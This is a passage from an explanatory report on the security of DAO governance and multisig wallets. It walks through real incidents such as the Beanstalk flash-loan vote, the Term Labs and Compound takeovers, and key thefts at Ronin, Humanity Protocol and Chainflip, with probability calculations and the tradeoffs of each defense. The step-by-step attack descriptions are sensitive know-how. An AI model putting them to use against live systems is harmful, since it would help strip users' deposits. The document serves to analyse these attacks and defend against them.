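A plan for Compound on the DAO website Goverland shows how it can work. A council of five would propose changes to lending-market settings, with three members needed to approve each one. COMP holders would then have three days to object, and 400,000 votes against a change would block it. If objections reached 200,000 votes, holders would get another three days. A change that was not blocked would then wait one day in a timelock. The 300,000 opposing votes in the earlier example would be enough to extend the objection period, but opponents would need another 100,000 to stop the change. Its supporters would not have to vote.

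An optimistic proposal passes if nobody votes, whereas an ordinary one fails. An attacker who could submit optimistic proposals freely might keep sending bad ones until the holders grew tired of voting them down. Pahari and colleagues write that, for this reason, only a designated authority can start an optimistic proposal.

Maker, another lending project, has no voting period. Holders lock up their tokens and place their votes behind a proposal, and a new proposal takes effect whenever it has more votes than the current leader. If the leader has 100,000 votes, a new proposal could win with 100,001 fresh votes, or with 50,001 votes switched from the leader, which would then have 49,999. Votes that stay on the leading proposal therefore protect the system against a takeover, which becomes easier as those votes move away. If voters switch to a new proposal and later switch back, the old one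 wins again, although some of its changes can run only once.

Anyone can submit a proposal to Maker's contract, but Maker's voting website shows only those its core team puts forward. Pahari and colleagues treat this filtering as Maker's protection against malicious proposals. It protects voters who use the website, but the contract accepts votes for any proposal.

### With an official or without one

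Automatic execution removes the officials who might refuse to carry out a valid decision or stop a malicious one. Swerve stalled because its signers stopped answering messages, which cannot happen to a DAO with a contract like Compound's. But in October 2023 an attacker put a proposal to Synthetify's DAO that would give the attacker its assets. Ma and colleagues report that no member took an active part in the seven-day vote, and the DAO lost $230,000.

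Whether a DAO should keep an official who can refuse to carry out a vote depends on how much power that official holds. Signers who hold the treasury in a multisig wallet can refuse a payment that voters approved, but they can also make one that nobody voted for. Compound separates these powers. Its timelock controls the treasury, anyone can execute what voters approve, and a group of community signers can cancel a proposal before it runs. Those signers could misuse that power to keep the DAO from acting, but not to spend its money.

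## Takeovers with borrowed or bought votes

A governance contract like Compound's counts votes from whoever holds the tokens, regardless of how long or why they hold them. Anyone who obtains enough tokens can therefore win a vote without stealing a key or finding a bug. In the best-known case, the attacker held the winning votes for only a single transaction.

### Beanstalk, April 2022

Beanstalk was an Ethereum project that issued the bean, a currency meant to stay at one dollar. Users who deposited beans or certain related tokens got votes in its DAO. On April 16, 2022, an attacker bought beans and deposited them to gain the right to make proposals. gmhacker.eth later rebuilt the attack in code in *Hack Analysis* and budgeted about 70 ether for this step, worth a little over $200,000 at the time of the attack.

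The attacker then filed two proposals, one to transfer the project's assets to the attacker and the other to send $250,000 worth of beans to Ukraine's official cryptocurrency donation address. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody could read the first proposal's code, because the proposal only named an address where the attacker would put the code later.

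Ordinarily, Beanstalk's contract executed a proposal only after voting had ended. For urgent repairs there was also an emergency function, which executed a proposal immediately if it met three conditions:

- someone had filed it at least one day earlier;
- voting was still open;
- at least two-thirds of all votes supported it at that moment.

The attacker waited a day and then met the last condition with flash loans. A flash loan requires no collateral, but the borrower must take and repay it within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the network undoes the transaction, including the loan, so the lender risks almost nothing and can lend very large sums to a stranger.

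On April 17, in one transaction, the attacker:

1. borrowed $1 billion in three dollar-pegged currencies from Aave, a lending service, along with about $32 million in beans and almost $12 million in another currency from two exchanges;
2. exchanged this money for tokens that Beanstalk accepted as deposits;
3. deposited them, which immediately added votes to the proposal the attacker already supported;
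4. called the emergency function, which executed the proposal and sent Beanstalk's assets to the attacker;
5. exchanged the tokens back and repaid the loans.

Wango and colleagues put the attacker's share of the votes at 80% but show no calculation. The contract's code shows only that the share was at least two-thirds, because the emergency function would not have run with less.

Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The attacker kept 24,930.71 ether, worth $76.2 million, according to Merkle Science's *Hack Track*. Most of the difference was in beans, which the project's team destroyed.

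The day's wait gave users a chance to notice the proposal but did not protect against the loan, because the contract counted votes after the wait and acted on them immediately. The project's leaders admitted that their way of measuring votes could not withstand flash loans. They disagreed with their auditor, Omniscia, about who should have caught the flaw. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Omniscia said the deployed code differed from the code it had audited, which the developers disputed. Beanstalk then removed its voting contract and put a multisig wallet in charge.

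### What a balance snapshot stops

A balance snapshot taken before the vote, like Compound's, would have stopped this attack, because the attacker would have had to return the borrowed tokens before the contract recorded balances.

Someone who buys tokens just before the snapshot and sells them just after it can still vote with all of them. So can someone who takes an ordinary loan, which can last for days or months. The borrower must post collateral and pay interest, but doesn't bear the risk that the token's price will fall, because the debt is owed in tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues describe an alleged attempt at Maker in early 2022, when the entrepreneur Justin Sun presumably borrowed a large number of governance tokens. Other people noticed, and the borrower returned the tokens without voting.

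Snapshots also give little protection if they follow a proposal too soon. If a DAO takes its snapshot one block after a proposal is filed, an attacker can buy tokens and file the proposal at the same time, and other holders have almost no time to delegate their own tokens.

### When a takeover pays

A purchased takeover is profitable if

G > C − R,

where G is the value of what the attacker can take, C is the cost of getting the votes, including fees, and R is what the attacker gets for selling the tokens afterward.

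Suppose a DAO's treasury holds $700,000, and an attacker has to spend $1 million on tokens to win a vote. The attack is still profitable if the attacker can resell the tokens for $400,000 after the theft, because the net cost is then $600,000 and the profit is $100,000. A DAO that compares its treasury only with the purchase price of a majority will overestimate its safety.

G should exclude the DAO's own governance tokens, since their price is likely to collapse after a theft. But it should include everything else the vote can transfer, such as users' deposits, even if the DAO does not count them as part of its treasury.

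The attacker also has to consider the chance of failure. According to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026), an attacker at Moonwell, a lending service, put $1.08 million at risk in March 2026 with tokens that had cost roughly $1,800. Even if the tokens became worthless afterward, an attacker would profit on average from such a gamble if its chance of success were better than 1 in 600.

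### Term Labs, August 2026

Term Labs ran vaults in which people deposited ether or USDC, a dollar-pegged currency, for outside managers to lend. Depositors could vote to veto the managers' changes, but only after converting their vault shares into a separate voting token, and almost nobody did. According to *Term Finance Governance Takeover*, by the insurer Nexus Mutual, nobody voted in any of the five veto votes between August 2025 and June 2026. In the main ether vault, only one account could vote, and it held 0.05 voting tokens.

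On August 17, 2026, an attacker deposited 0.5 ether in that vault and converted the resulting shares into 0.4852 voting tokens. The attacker then had

0.4852 / 0.5352 = 90.66%

of the votes. Sentora's *Governance as an Attack Surface* gives the cost as about $951. At the price on the day of the theft, 0.5 ether would have been worth nearly $1,200, but the difference hardly matters here. A second account put $5 into each of five USDC vaults and got all the votes in each.

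Rekt's *Term Labs* reports that a proposal needed 50% support and 5% participation, and that voting lasted a little over six days. But the contract measured participation against the voting tokens in existence rather than deposits, so one person with half a token could meet the 5% requirement. Making a proposal required no tokens.

The attacker copied the title and text of Term's routine veto votes, including the instruction to vote yes to block a manager's change. A depositor who followed this instruction would have voted for the theft. The proposal's first actions switched off a seven-day delay meant for dangerous transactions. The rest recalled the vault's ether from its investments and sent it to a program that forwarded everything to the attacker.

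The proposal was public for six days, and the address that would receive the money appeared in it six times. The attacker executed the proposal on August 23, twelve seconds after voting closed, and took 2,841.74 ether. Another transaction 22 minutes later took about $1.68 million from the USDC vaults.

The attacker held a majority of the few voting tokens that existed. In *Term Finance*, an analysis written that morning, Sawinyh (2026) argued that the attacker had not needed a majority, because the attacker's deposit was only 0.017% of the ether vault. That figure is a share of the deposits, which carried no votes.

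About an hour and a half after the theft, the vault's largest depositor converted 2,837 shares into voting tokens. This depositor owned nearly all of the vault, which had only about 2,838 shares when the attacker joined. If the depositor had converted those 2,837 shares before the attack, the attacker would have had about 0.02% of the votes.

In the profit condition, G was about $8.5 million and C was about $1,000, so the attacker could ignore R. Control was cheap because its price depended only on how many depositors had claimed their votes, not on how much money the vaults held.

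### Hifi Finance, October 2026

Less is known about the takeover of Hifi Finance, another lending project. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* relies on one blockchain researcher, Spreek, who said an attacker won a last-minute vote using money from four Tornado Cash transfers. Tornado Cash mixes users' funds to hide their origin. The attacker then created 25 million governance tokens, and about $1 million of users' collateral left the project.

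G was therefore about $1 million, but the article does not give the cost of the votes, so the attacker's profit is unknown.

Hifi had looked vulnerable for years. Feichtinger and colleagues surveyed it in March 2024 and found that, on average, holders of only 1.98% of its tokens voted on a proposal. Three accounts each held more tokens than the total delegated for voting, and nobody had the power to cancel a proposal. But Hifi seemed a poor target by one of the survey's measures, because its treasury was worth almost nothing compared with its delegated tokens. If Spreek's account is right, the attacker instead took money from users, which was not part of that measure.

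### Compound, July 2024

The attempt on Compound was much more expensive. In 2024, according to DL News, a group of investors led by someone known as Humpy tried to move about $24 million from Compound's treasury into a private vault. Pahari and colleagues traced 563,790 tokens to 29 accounts, which had bought them through four exchanges over four months. The group borrowed another 118,089 from Compound's own lending service. Other members suspected the group had about 325,000 tokens, less than half the true number.

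The group made three proposals. The first two failed, and opposing votes fell from one proposal to the next, probably because members expected each new one to fail as well. On the third, the group waited until the last 34 minutes to cast 563,591 of the 682,191 votes in favor. The final vote came eight minutes before the deadline.

Until then the proposal had 118,600 of the 400,000 votes it needed for a quorum. Anyone checking the tally an hour before voting ended would reasonably have expected it to fail. It passed by fewer than 50,000 votes, with the support of just under 7% of all tokens.

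Researchers call this kind of last-minute voting vote sniping. In the Moonwell case, the security firm Blockful warned that the attacker might have more tokens in hidden wallets and use them to vote in the last block. Since anyone can open many accounts, members can never be sure they have counted all of an opponent's votes.

It is debatable whether the Compound group attacked the DAO or simply won a vote. The group paid for most of its tokens and followed the rules in the code, like an investor buying up a company's shares. One test is whether all holders benefit in proportion to what they own. DigixDAO's token holders voted to dissolve that project and distribute its ether, which was worth more than all its governance tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues do not consider this an attack, because everyone received a proportional share. Compound's other holders had no such share in the private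 vault. The contract, however, applies the same rules to both kinds of proposal.

The dispute at Compound ended in a truce. Compound later gave signers the power to cancel proposals and added its extension for late votes. Pahari and colleagues found seven other DAOs, including Uniswap and Gitcoin, with the weaknesses the group had exploited at Compound: anyone could buy votes, voting ended at a fixed time, and nobody could step in to stop a malicious proposal.

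### The Indexed Finance standoff

Indexed Finance was a portfolio-management project that most users had abandoned after a hack in 2021. Its timelock still held some valuable tokens. On November 16, 2023, an attacker bought governance tokens, delegated their votes, proposed to take over the timelock, voted for the proposal and sold the tokens, all within ten hours.

The attacker sold the tokens before the result was known, which avoided most of the risk that the theft would reduce their price. In the profit condition, R was close to C, so the attempt may have cost little more than trading fees. But the sale left the attacker with fewer tokens than a proposer had to keep, so anyone could have canceled the proposal. Nobody did, but one of the founders called on users to vote against it, and they narrowly defeated it.

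Fearing another attempt, the remaining members proposed to transfer the timelock to a contract that nobody controlled, which would have locked the assets forever. The next day, November 22, a different account made a similar takeover proposal with more tokens than the first attacker had bought, and the members did not have enough votes to defeat it.

The second attacker had bought the tokens after voting on the members' proposal had begun, so those tokens did not count in that vote. The members could therefore destroy access to the assets before the attacker could take them.

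Neither side wanted this. They negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions, and the attacker withdrew the proposal for about $10,000, which a neutral contract held until the withdrawal was complete. Control of the timelock then passed to a multisig wallet run by former contributors. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the outcome of the first attack to luck. In the second, the snapshot happened to favor the defenders, but it would have excluded them if events had occurred in a slightly different order.

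### How often this happens, and how few people vote

Feichtinger and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, classified 28 incidents by the methods the attackers used:

| Method | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Control of tokens | 14 |
| Deceptive or faulty interfaces, and human behavior | 9 |
| Flaws in code or protocol | 9 |
| Bribery | 4 |

The numbers add up to more than 28 because eight incidents combined several methods. For example, the attacker who took over Tornado Cash's DAO in 2023 bought tokens and disguised the proposal. Half the incidents involved control of tokens and only one in seven involved bribery, so the spread is less even than the survey suggests. The researchers collected cases from papers, news reports, social media and experts, so they could have missed attempts that nobody noticed, and bribery is probably the easiest kind to hide.

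Low turnout reduces the number of tokens an attacker must borrow or buy. A study of 26 DAOs' voting records found that, on average, only 5% of all tokens were used to vote. If opponents turn out at that rate, an attacker needs a little over 5% of the tokens to win, about a tenth of what a majority of the whole supply would require. Even among delegated tokens, only about a third were used. In six of the DAOs, at least one account held more tokens than the total delegated, so its owner could have won a vote alone by delegating them in time.

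Attackers sometimes check how many people are paying attention. Before the theft from Synthetify in October 2023, the attacker spent two months filing more than 20 meaningless proposals, and nobody else voted on any of them.

It is hard to tell from public data how many tokens an attacker could buy. Feichtinger and colleagues measured how many were available on Uniswap, an exchange run by smart contracts. They warned that their figures were a lower limit, because outsiders cannot easily see how many tokens are for sale on exchanges run by ordinary companies. For Compound in March 2024, the tokens on Uniswap amounted to about 15% of the votes in a typical decision, which suggests that a takeover would have been difficult, but the Compound group was buying through company-run exchanges by that spring or soon after.

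A higher quorum would make a takeover more expensive, but it can also prevent a DAO from deciding anything. Abracadabra, which once held more than $6 billion, failed in its first attempt to approve its own closure. It then reduced its quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million and passed the proposal in October 2026. The 300 million tokens were worth only about $26,000 (Harrison, 2026, *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*). A quorum set as a number of tokens becomes cheaper to meet as their price falls, so almost anyone may be able to afford a declining project's quorum, even if the number of tokens looks adequate.

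### Buying votes without buying tokens

Instead of buying tokens, an attacker can pay holders for their votes. With Paladin Lending, token holders put their tokens in a pool and collect fees from people who borrow the votes. A smart contract holds the tokens and delegates their votes to the borrower until the fee runs out. The borrower never controls the tokens, so doesn't need collateral. Feichtinger and colleagues found that Paladin's pools were too small for anyone to take over a DAO with them alone.

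Small holders have a reason to sell their votes cheaply. Suppose someone holds $100 of tokens that would become worthless if an attack succeeded, and their votes have a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome. Refusing a bribe reduces their expected loss by only one cent, so they gain by accepting even ten cents. If all holders reason this way, an attacker could buy a majority of the votes for a tiny fraction of the tokens' market price, and the holders would lose much more than they received.

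Delegates may be easier to bribe than large holders because they can control many votes while owning few tokens. But most are publicly known, at least by a pseudonym, and they risk their reputations and possibly criminal charges if they take a bribe.

Members can see what happens in a public pool like Paladin's, but researchers have published working prototypes of hidden ones, called Dark DAOs, which would buy votes without revealing the trade to other voters. As of 2024, Feichtinger and colleagues knew of none in use. If one did operate, a sudden rise in support could come from bribed holders who had owned their tokens for years, so watching for large token purchases would not reveal the bribery.

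### What the remedies cost

Several remedies make an attacker hold tokens for longer. Wango and colleagues propose time-weighted voting, in which a holder's votes depend on a series of snapshots:

votes = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₘbₘ,

where each b is the holder's balance in one snapshot and each w is the importance the DAO gives to that snapshot. Flash loans do not appear in any of the balances.

If Compound had averaged balances over the previous 12 monthly snapshots, the group that spent four months buying 563,790 tokens would have received at most a third as many votes, about 188,000, and its proposal would have failed by a wide margin. But the group could have bought the tokens and waited a year, so averaging makes a takeover harder without ruling it out.

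Time-weighted voting also reduces the influence of honest newcomers and prevents allies from buying tokens to help in an emergency. Established holders gain power even if they no longer care about the project, and a young DAO gets little protection because nobody has held tokens for long. The extra calculations raise transaction fees and create more places for bugs. Someone also has to decide how much each snapshot counts, and whoever controls that choice would have considerable influence over later votes. Wango and colleagues suggest that the community or a central third party could make it.

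Curve, a currency exchange, makes voters lock up their tokens for up to four years. Votes depend on the number of tokens and the time left on the lock. For example, 1,000 tokens locked for four years might carry 1,000 votes at first, 500 after two years and 250 after three. Wango and colleagues report no successful flash-loan attack on Curve's governance. Locking also discourages attackers from buying tokens, because they cannot resell them before the theft affects the price. The first Indexed Finance attacker sold within hours, which a lock would have prevented.

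Honest voters face the same restriction, so they cannot sell if they need money or lose confidence in the project. Those who can afford to lock up tokens for years gain influence over those who cannot. Locking also does little to deter attacks when votes are extremely cheap. The Term Labs attacker could have lost the entire $951 and still made about $8.5 million.

Angle, Origin and Frax counter last-minute voting by extending a vote by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. At Compound in 2024, this rule would have applied during the last 34 minutes and given opponents two days to find the additional votes they needed, fewer than 50,000. Those votes would have had to come from people who already had them at the snapshot, since later purchases and delegations would not have counted.

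An attacker can still partly avoid such a rule. The Compound group could have cast just over 400,000 votes early to meet the quorum and kept the other 280,000 for the final minutes. Opponents would have had more warning but might still have underestimated the group's strength. A rule that extends voting whenever the likely result changes late would handle this better, although repeated changes could keep a decision open for a long time. Decentraland's members have discussed both such extensions and random closing times.

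Lido allows only opposing votes at the end of voting, so nobody can push a proposal through at the last moment. But opponents can still block one by holding back their votes until the final minutes, when supporters can no longer respond. This is probably a good tradeoff for a DAO that fears theft more than delay, because it can vote again on a useful proposal but may never recover stolen money.

A DAO can also reduce G by limiting how much a single proposal can control. If no proposal can spend more than 5% of the treasury, a takeover that costs 10% of the treasury's value is unprofitable unless the attacker can pass several proposals before anyone reacts. Large legitimate payments then also require several proposals. The limit must also cover users' deposits and the power to create new tokens. No single proposal must be able to remove the limit, or an attacker could lift it first, much as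 the Term Labs attacker switched off the delay.

Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, has added a second chamber, the Citizens' House, where each approved member has one vote regardless of how many tokens they own. A buyer who controls the token vote gains no votes there. The system requires someone to decide who counts as a person and who may join, and members can still take bribes.

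## Stolen and concentrated signing keys

A thief with enough private keys to meet a multisig wallet's threshold can approve transactions without buying votes or waiting for a poll to close. The thief must steal several keys, but that is much harder than stealing one only if the keys fail independently.

### Nine keys or one company

Suppose a wallet needs five of nine signatures, and a thief has a 5% chance of getting each key in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that the thief gets exactly k keys is

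C(9,k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(9−k),

where C(9,k) is the number of ways to pick k keys out of nine. For k = 5 this is 126 × 0.05^5 × 0.95^4, or about 0.000032. Adding the much smaller chances for six, seven, eight and nine keys gives 0.000033, about 1 in 30,000.

If one organization keeps five of the keys on its own network, where a single break-in exposes them all, the chance of theft is 5%, the same as for a wallet with one key. Outsiders can't see that the keys are kept together, because the blockchain still shows nine addresses and requires five signatures.

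If the organization keeps only four keys, the thief has to break in (5%) and also steal at least one of the other five keys (1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%). The chance of both is about 1 in 88, which is still 340 times the risk with independent keys.

The 5% is only an illustration. At 1% per key, the chance would be about 1 in 80 million if the keys were independent and 1 in 100 if five were kept in one place, so concentration matters even more when each key is well protected.

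### Ronin, March 2022

Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis built for its game *Axie Infinity*. Players moved money between Ethereum and Ronin over a bridge, which held their deposits on Ethereum and issued matching tokens on Ronin. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of the nine validators, the computers that run Ronin.

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, and the Axie DAO ran another. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, Sky Mavis asked the DAO to help distribute free transactions, and the DAO gave the company permission to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

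Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building*, describes how an attacker deceived a Sky Mavis employee with a targeted message and through that employee got into the company's systems and its four validators. The attacker then used one of the company's servers, which the DAO's validator still trusted, to get the fifth signature. On March 23, 2022, the attacker took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC from the bridge in two transactions.

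Ronin reported five stolen private keys, but by its own description the attacker may never have had the DAO's key, since it was enough to be able to make the DAO's validator sign. A list of who held each key would have shown Sky Mavis with four, one short of the threshold. Only a list of everyone who could make each key sign would have shown that Sky Mavis could also obtain the fifth signature.

The theft went unnoticed for six days because nobody was monitoring large withdrawals. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the team discovered it on March 29, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. UPI (2022) reported that in April the FBI valued the theft at $620 million and attributed it to Lazarus Group and APT38, hackers associated with North Korea.

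Ronin raised the threshold to eight, replaced Sky Mavis's validators and began recruiting more. It called the small number of validators the root cause, which is only partly right. Nine validators would have been enough if the thief had needed to break into five separate organizations. Adding validators without raising the threshold would have made theft easier. If each key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the chance of a thief getting at least five of 21 keys is about 1 in 300. Ronin had originally set the threshold at five because some validators often fell behind the network, and a higher threshold could have delayed withdrawals.

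### Low thresholds

Keeping keys independent helps little when the threshold is very low. Horizon, a bridge run by the US company Harmony, required two of five signatures when thieves took $100 million from it in June 2022. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least two of five independent keys is about 1 in 44. The FBI blamed the same two North Korean groups, according to GigaLaw's *FBI Blames Hackers Linked to North Korea for $100 Million Crypto Theft*.

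StablR, a European company that issues a dollar token (USDR) and a euro token (EURR), controlled the creation of new tokens with a multisig wallet that needed only one of three signatures. Such a wallet is more vulnerable to theft than a single key, because a thief needs only one of the three keys. If each key independently has a 1 in 20 chance of being stolen, the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 1 in 7. The wallet does protect against lost keys, since any one of the three is enough to sign.

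On the night of May 23, 2026, an attacker used one signer's key to become an administrator, remove the existing owners and create 8.35 million USDR and 4.5 million EURR, worth about $13.5 million at face value. The Block's *StablR's EURR and USDR depeg after attacker mints $13.5 million* (2026) attributes this account to the security firm Blockaid. Few people were trading the tokens, so the attacker sold about $10.4 million of them for only an estimated $2.8 million in the first hours.

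The damage went well beyond what the attacker earned. USDR fell as low as 40 cents, and the attacker used the wallet's administrative powers to destroy about 2.7 million EURR in someone else's account. The investigator ZachXBT warned the public during the theft, but StablR first commented about eight hours after the attacker apparently stopped. The Cryptonomist (2026) reported that the company later suspended the issue and redemption of both tokens and said they were not fully backed.

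Kelp DAO, a much larger project, effectively had no threshold because it relied on a single outside verifier to confirm messages between two blockchains. In April 2026 an attacker compromised that verifier and took $292 million, according to the security firm Runtime Verification.

### Humanity Protocol's laptop

Humanity Protocol, which verifies people's identities by scanning their palms, had more sensible thresholds. Its Safe wallets needed three of six signatures on Ethereum and three of five on BNB Smart Chain. If the keys had been independent and each had a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least three would have been about 1 in 450 on Ethereum and 1 in 860 on BNB Smart Chain.

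Humanity Protocol hired the security firm Quantstamp to investigate a theft on June 8, 2026. Quantstamp's *Investigation Summary* (2026) traces the theft to an email that a director received three days earlier, supposedly from the South Korean exchange Bithumb. The director opened the attachment, filled in the spreadsheet and replied. Malware then gave the attacker remote control of the director's Windows computer, and neither of the computer's two antivirus programs detected the malware. The attacker copied the keys from the computer and used them to replace the code behind the project's token, create new tokens and sell them. The Defiant's *Humanity Protocol Traces $36M Hack to Single Malware-Infected Machine* puts the loss at an estimated $36 million.

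Both investigations found that three keys for the BNB Smart Chain wallet, enough to meet its threshold, came from one computer, but they differ about the Ethereum theft. The project's own report, which The Defiant summarizes, lists seven stolen keys, including three of the six for the Ethereum wallet. Two days later, Quantstamp attributed the Ethereum theft to the key of one ordinary account. The attacker's version fits the project's report better. In a message on the blockchain, the attacker described being relieved to find "just one guy with six signer keys in his metamask" (MetaMask is a browser-based wallet).

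Rekt's *Humanity Protocol* recounts how one computer came to hold so many keys. The chief executive told CoinTelegraph that the keys for some contracts were "set up in one place and then dispersed". Backups remained on the director's computer after the keys were handed out, and had been there for about a year. They would not have existed if each signer had generated a key on their own device. Even apart from the backups, only four people held the Ethereum wallet's six keys.

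Some observers doubted that there had been a theft. The security firm PeckShield argued that the project had staged it, noting that the attacker also controlled a trading firm's keys, which should not have been on the same computer. ZachXBT had raised the same suspicion but withdrew it after tracing the funds. The signatures cannot show whether there was a theft, because an insider's would be equally valid.

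### One signature from many shares

In the wallets described so far, each signer has a complete key and the blockchain or smart contract counts the signatures. With a threshold signature, the group has one key, which never exists in one place. Each member holds a share of it, and enough members together can produce one ordinary signature.

The toy RSA key from the start of this report, with n = 33 and a private exponent of 7, can be split by giving one member the number 3 and another the number 4, which add up to 7. To sign the message 4, they separately compute 4^3 mod 33 = 31 and 4^4 mod 33 = 25. Anyone can then multiply the results to get 31 × 25 mod 33 = 16, the same signature as before, and neither member has revealed a share. This version needs both members. To let any two of several members sign, a group can hide the key in a straight line and give each member one point on it, because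 any two points determine the line. A threshold of three needs a curve that three points determine, and so on. ECDSA makes the arithmetic harder, so members have to exchange several rounds of messages for each signature.

Threshold signatures work on blockchains that have no multisig feature, and they save fees because the network checks only one signature. But the network cannot determine who signed or how many shares the signature required. A project's rules about which payments its members may sign exist only in the members' own software, and someone with enough shares can ignore them.

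The key shares also need to be under separate control. Multichain, another bridge, divided its keys among a network of servers. In July 2023 its team announced that all those servers ran under the personal cloud account of the chief executive, known as Zhaojun, whom Chinese police had detained in May. More than $125 million had left the bridge for unknown addresses a week before the announcement. The team could not reach the servers without Zhaojun, so it had been unable to maintain parts of the service even before the money disappeared. One arrest was therefore enough to disable the bridge, and dividing the keys had left it about as exposed to theft as a single key would have.

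### Chainflip, November 2026

Chainflip, an exchange for trading between blockchains, keeps its funds in vaults whose keys are divided among its validators. On November 21, 2026, an attacker took about $12.6 million, nearly everything in the Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults, using valid signatures that Chainflip's network had never requested.

According to Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026), the attacker registered as a validator the day before the theft, with the minimum deposit. The network never assigned the new validator a key share, but prospective validators must be able to communicate with current ones, so the others accepted its connections seven minutes after it registered. The attacker apparently used those connections to exploit a memory flaw in a third-party networking library in the validator software, run code on validators' machines, and copy enough key shares to sign alone. Chainflip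 published this account two days after the theft and cautioned that it had not yet confirmed every step.

If the account is correct, the shares did not fail independently even though they were on separate machines. The common element was a company at Ronin, a computer at Humanity Protocol, and here the software that the network required all validators to run. Once an attack works on one such machine, repeating it on the next takes very little effort.

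THORChain, a similar exchange, had lost about $10 million from one vault in May 2026 because of flaws in the signing method itself. THORChain reported that an attacker had combined three flaws in its code for joint signing, none of which seemed serious alone. *One bad node* (Peterson, 2026) explains that the attacker ran a single validator in a network of more than 100. One validator's share of the key is normally useless alone, but the flaws let this validator work out the vault's entire key by taking part in the signing.

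A dishonest member can also sabotage a threshold key without stealing it. The security firm Trail of Bits found a weakness that allows this while reviewing Chainflip's code in 2023. It affected several such systems, and the firm disclosed it in *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024). When a group generates a key, one member can secretly raise the number of shares needed to use it. In the picture of points on a line, the member bends the line into a curve that two points no longer determine. Signatures from the expected number of members could then be invalid, and the group might find out only after it had placed money under the key's control.

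### Defenses and their limits

Giving keys to different people is not enough to separate their custody. Two signers at different companies may still use the same cloud provider, model of device or software. They may also open the same email, and a colleague of the Humanity Protocol director did receive the Bithumb message too. A wallet's designers can count how many keys a thief would get by controlling each company, machine, program or administrator, and change the arrangement wherever the count reaches the threshold. Some shared weaknesses will remain. For example, if the flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 do affect ECDSA, no way of distributing ECDSA keys would protect against them.

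Hardware wallets would have made the Humanity Protocol theft much harder, because they keep the private key on a separate device, where malware on a computer can't copy it. But the device has to generate the key securely. On July 30, 2026, attackers appear to have exploited a weakness in how some versions of the Coldcard hardware wallet's software generated keys, according to *Coinkite Coldcard Exploit* (2026), an article by the British law firm Irwin Mitchell. If every signer had used an affected Coldcard, one flaw could have exposed all the keys, so it makes sense for signers to use devices from several manufacturers. Keeping keys in hardware also does little for validators, which sign automatically. An attacker who controls a validator's machine may not need to copy the key if the machine will sign whatever the attacker sends it. Hardware also doesn't help when signers approve the wrong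 action themselves, as they did at Bybit and Drift.

Withdrawing old permissions takes little effort and would have left the Ronin attacker one signature short. People forget because an unused permission causes no trouble until someone abuses it. An expiry date would solve this. If the Axie DAO had granted its permission for 30 days, it would have lapsed long before March without anyone having to remember to withdraw it.

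Key rotation means replacing keys with new ones, either on a schedule or after a suspected theft. If Humanity Protocol had replaced its keys within the year, with each signer generating a new one separately, the old backups would have been useless. Rotation would not have prevented the Chainflip theft, since the attacker needed less than 20 hours from the first connection. Rotation also has to cover everything the old keys control. Humanity Protocol replaced its keys on BNB Smart Chain within hours, but its Ethereum wallet reportedly stayed compromised for at least 14 hours. Bitcoin remains under the old key until someone moves it to an address the new key controls. Chainflip had new keys by 08:21 on the morning of the theft, yet the attacker took another 10.48 bitcoin with the old key at 11:24, according to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*.

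Monitoring helps only if somebody can act in time. Chainflip's monitor posted a warning at 06:49, eight minutes after the first bitcoin left and 22 minutes before the attacker emptied the Ethereum vault. The team was still testing the monitor, which had given false alarms, so the warning did not alert anyone on duty. The first person able to respond came online at 07:52, and the Ethereum vault's new key took effect at 08:53. If the same response had begun at 06:49, it would have finished at about 07:50, some 40 minutes too late. Saving the Ethereum vault would have required a program that paused withdrawals automatically, and its false alarms would have interrupted honest customers. THORChain stopped trading and outgoing payments within eight minutes, by Peterson's account, but still lost the money.

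The table quantifies the tradeoff between theft and a frozen wallet, assuming that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen and, separately, a 5% chance of being lost or unavailable, and that the keys are independent.

| Signatures needed | Chance of theft | Chance of a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 2 of 5 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 3 of 6 | 1 in 450 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 5 of 9 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
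| 8 of 9 | 1 in 3 billion | 1 in 14 |
| 11 of 21 | 1 in 900 million | 1 in 900 million |

Ronin raised its threshold from five signatures to eight, which made theft far harder but meant that withdrawals would stop if any two validators were absent. Concentrating keys in one company also makes freezes more likely. If one company runs four of the nine validators, an outage there blocks every withdrawal at a threshold of eight, but at a threshold of five the other validators can still approve them.

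Requiring 11 of 21 signers looks better than requiring five of nine on both counts, but only if the group can find 21 signers who do not share an employer, supplier or software. Every payment and emergency repair would also have to wait for 11 signers.

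## Signers tricked into approving the wrong action

A thief who can't steal enough keys can try to trick their owners into approving the theft. The signatures are genuine, so the wallet correctly counts them. Attackers took about $1.5 billion this way from Bybit in February 2025, the largest cryptocurrency theft at the time, and about $285 million from Drift, a trading platform, in April 2026.

### What the signer sees and what the key signs

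Schneier's warning that a computer can show its owner one message and sign another applies to multisig wallets too. When a member of the charity's board reads "Pay the builder 20 ether" on the wallet's web page and agrees, the device that holds the member's key signs the ten fields that the page sends it, and those fields may describe a different payment.

Signers could spot the switch on the device's own screen, but it often shows too little. Some devices display only a hash, a string of 64 characters that nobody can interpret. Specialists call this blind signing, which means signing an action without being able to read what it will do.

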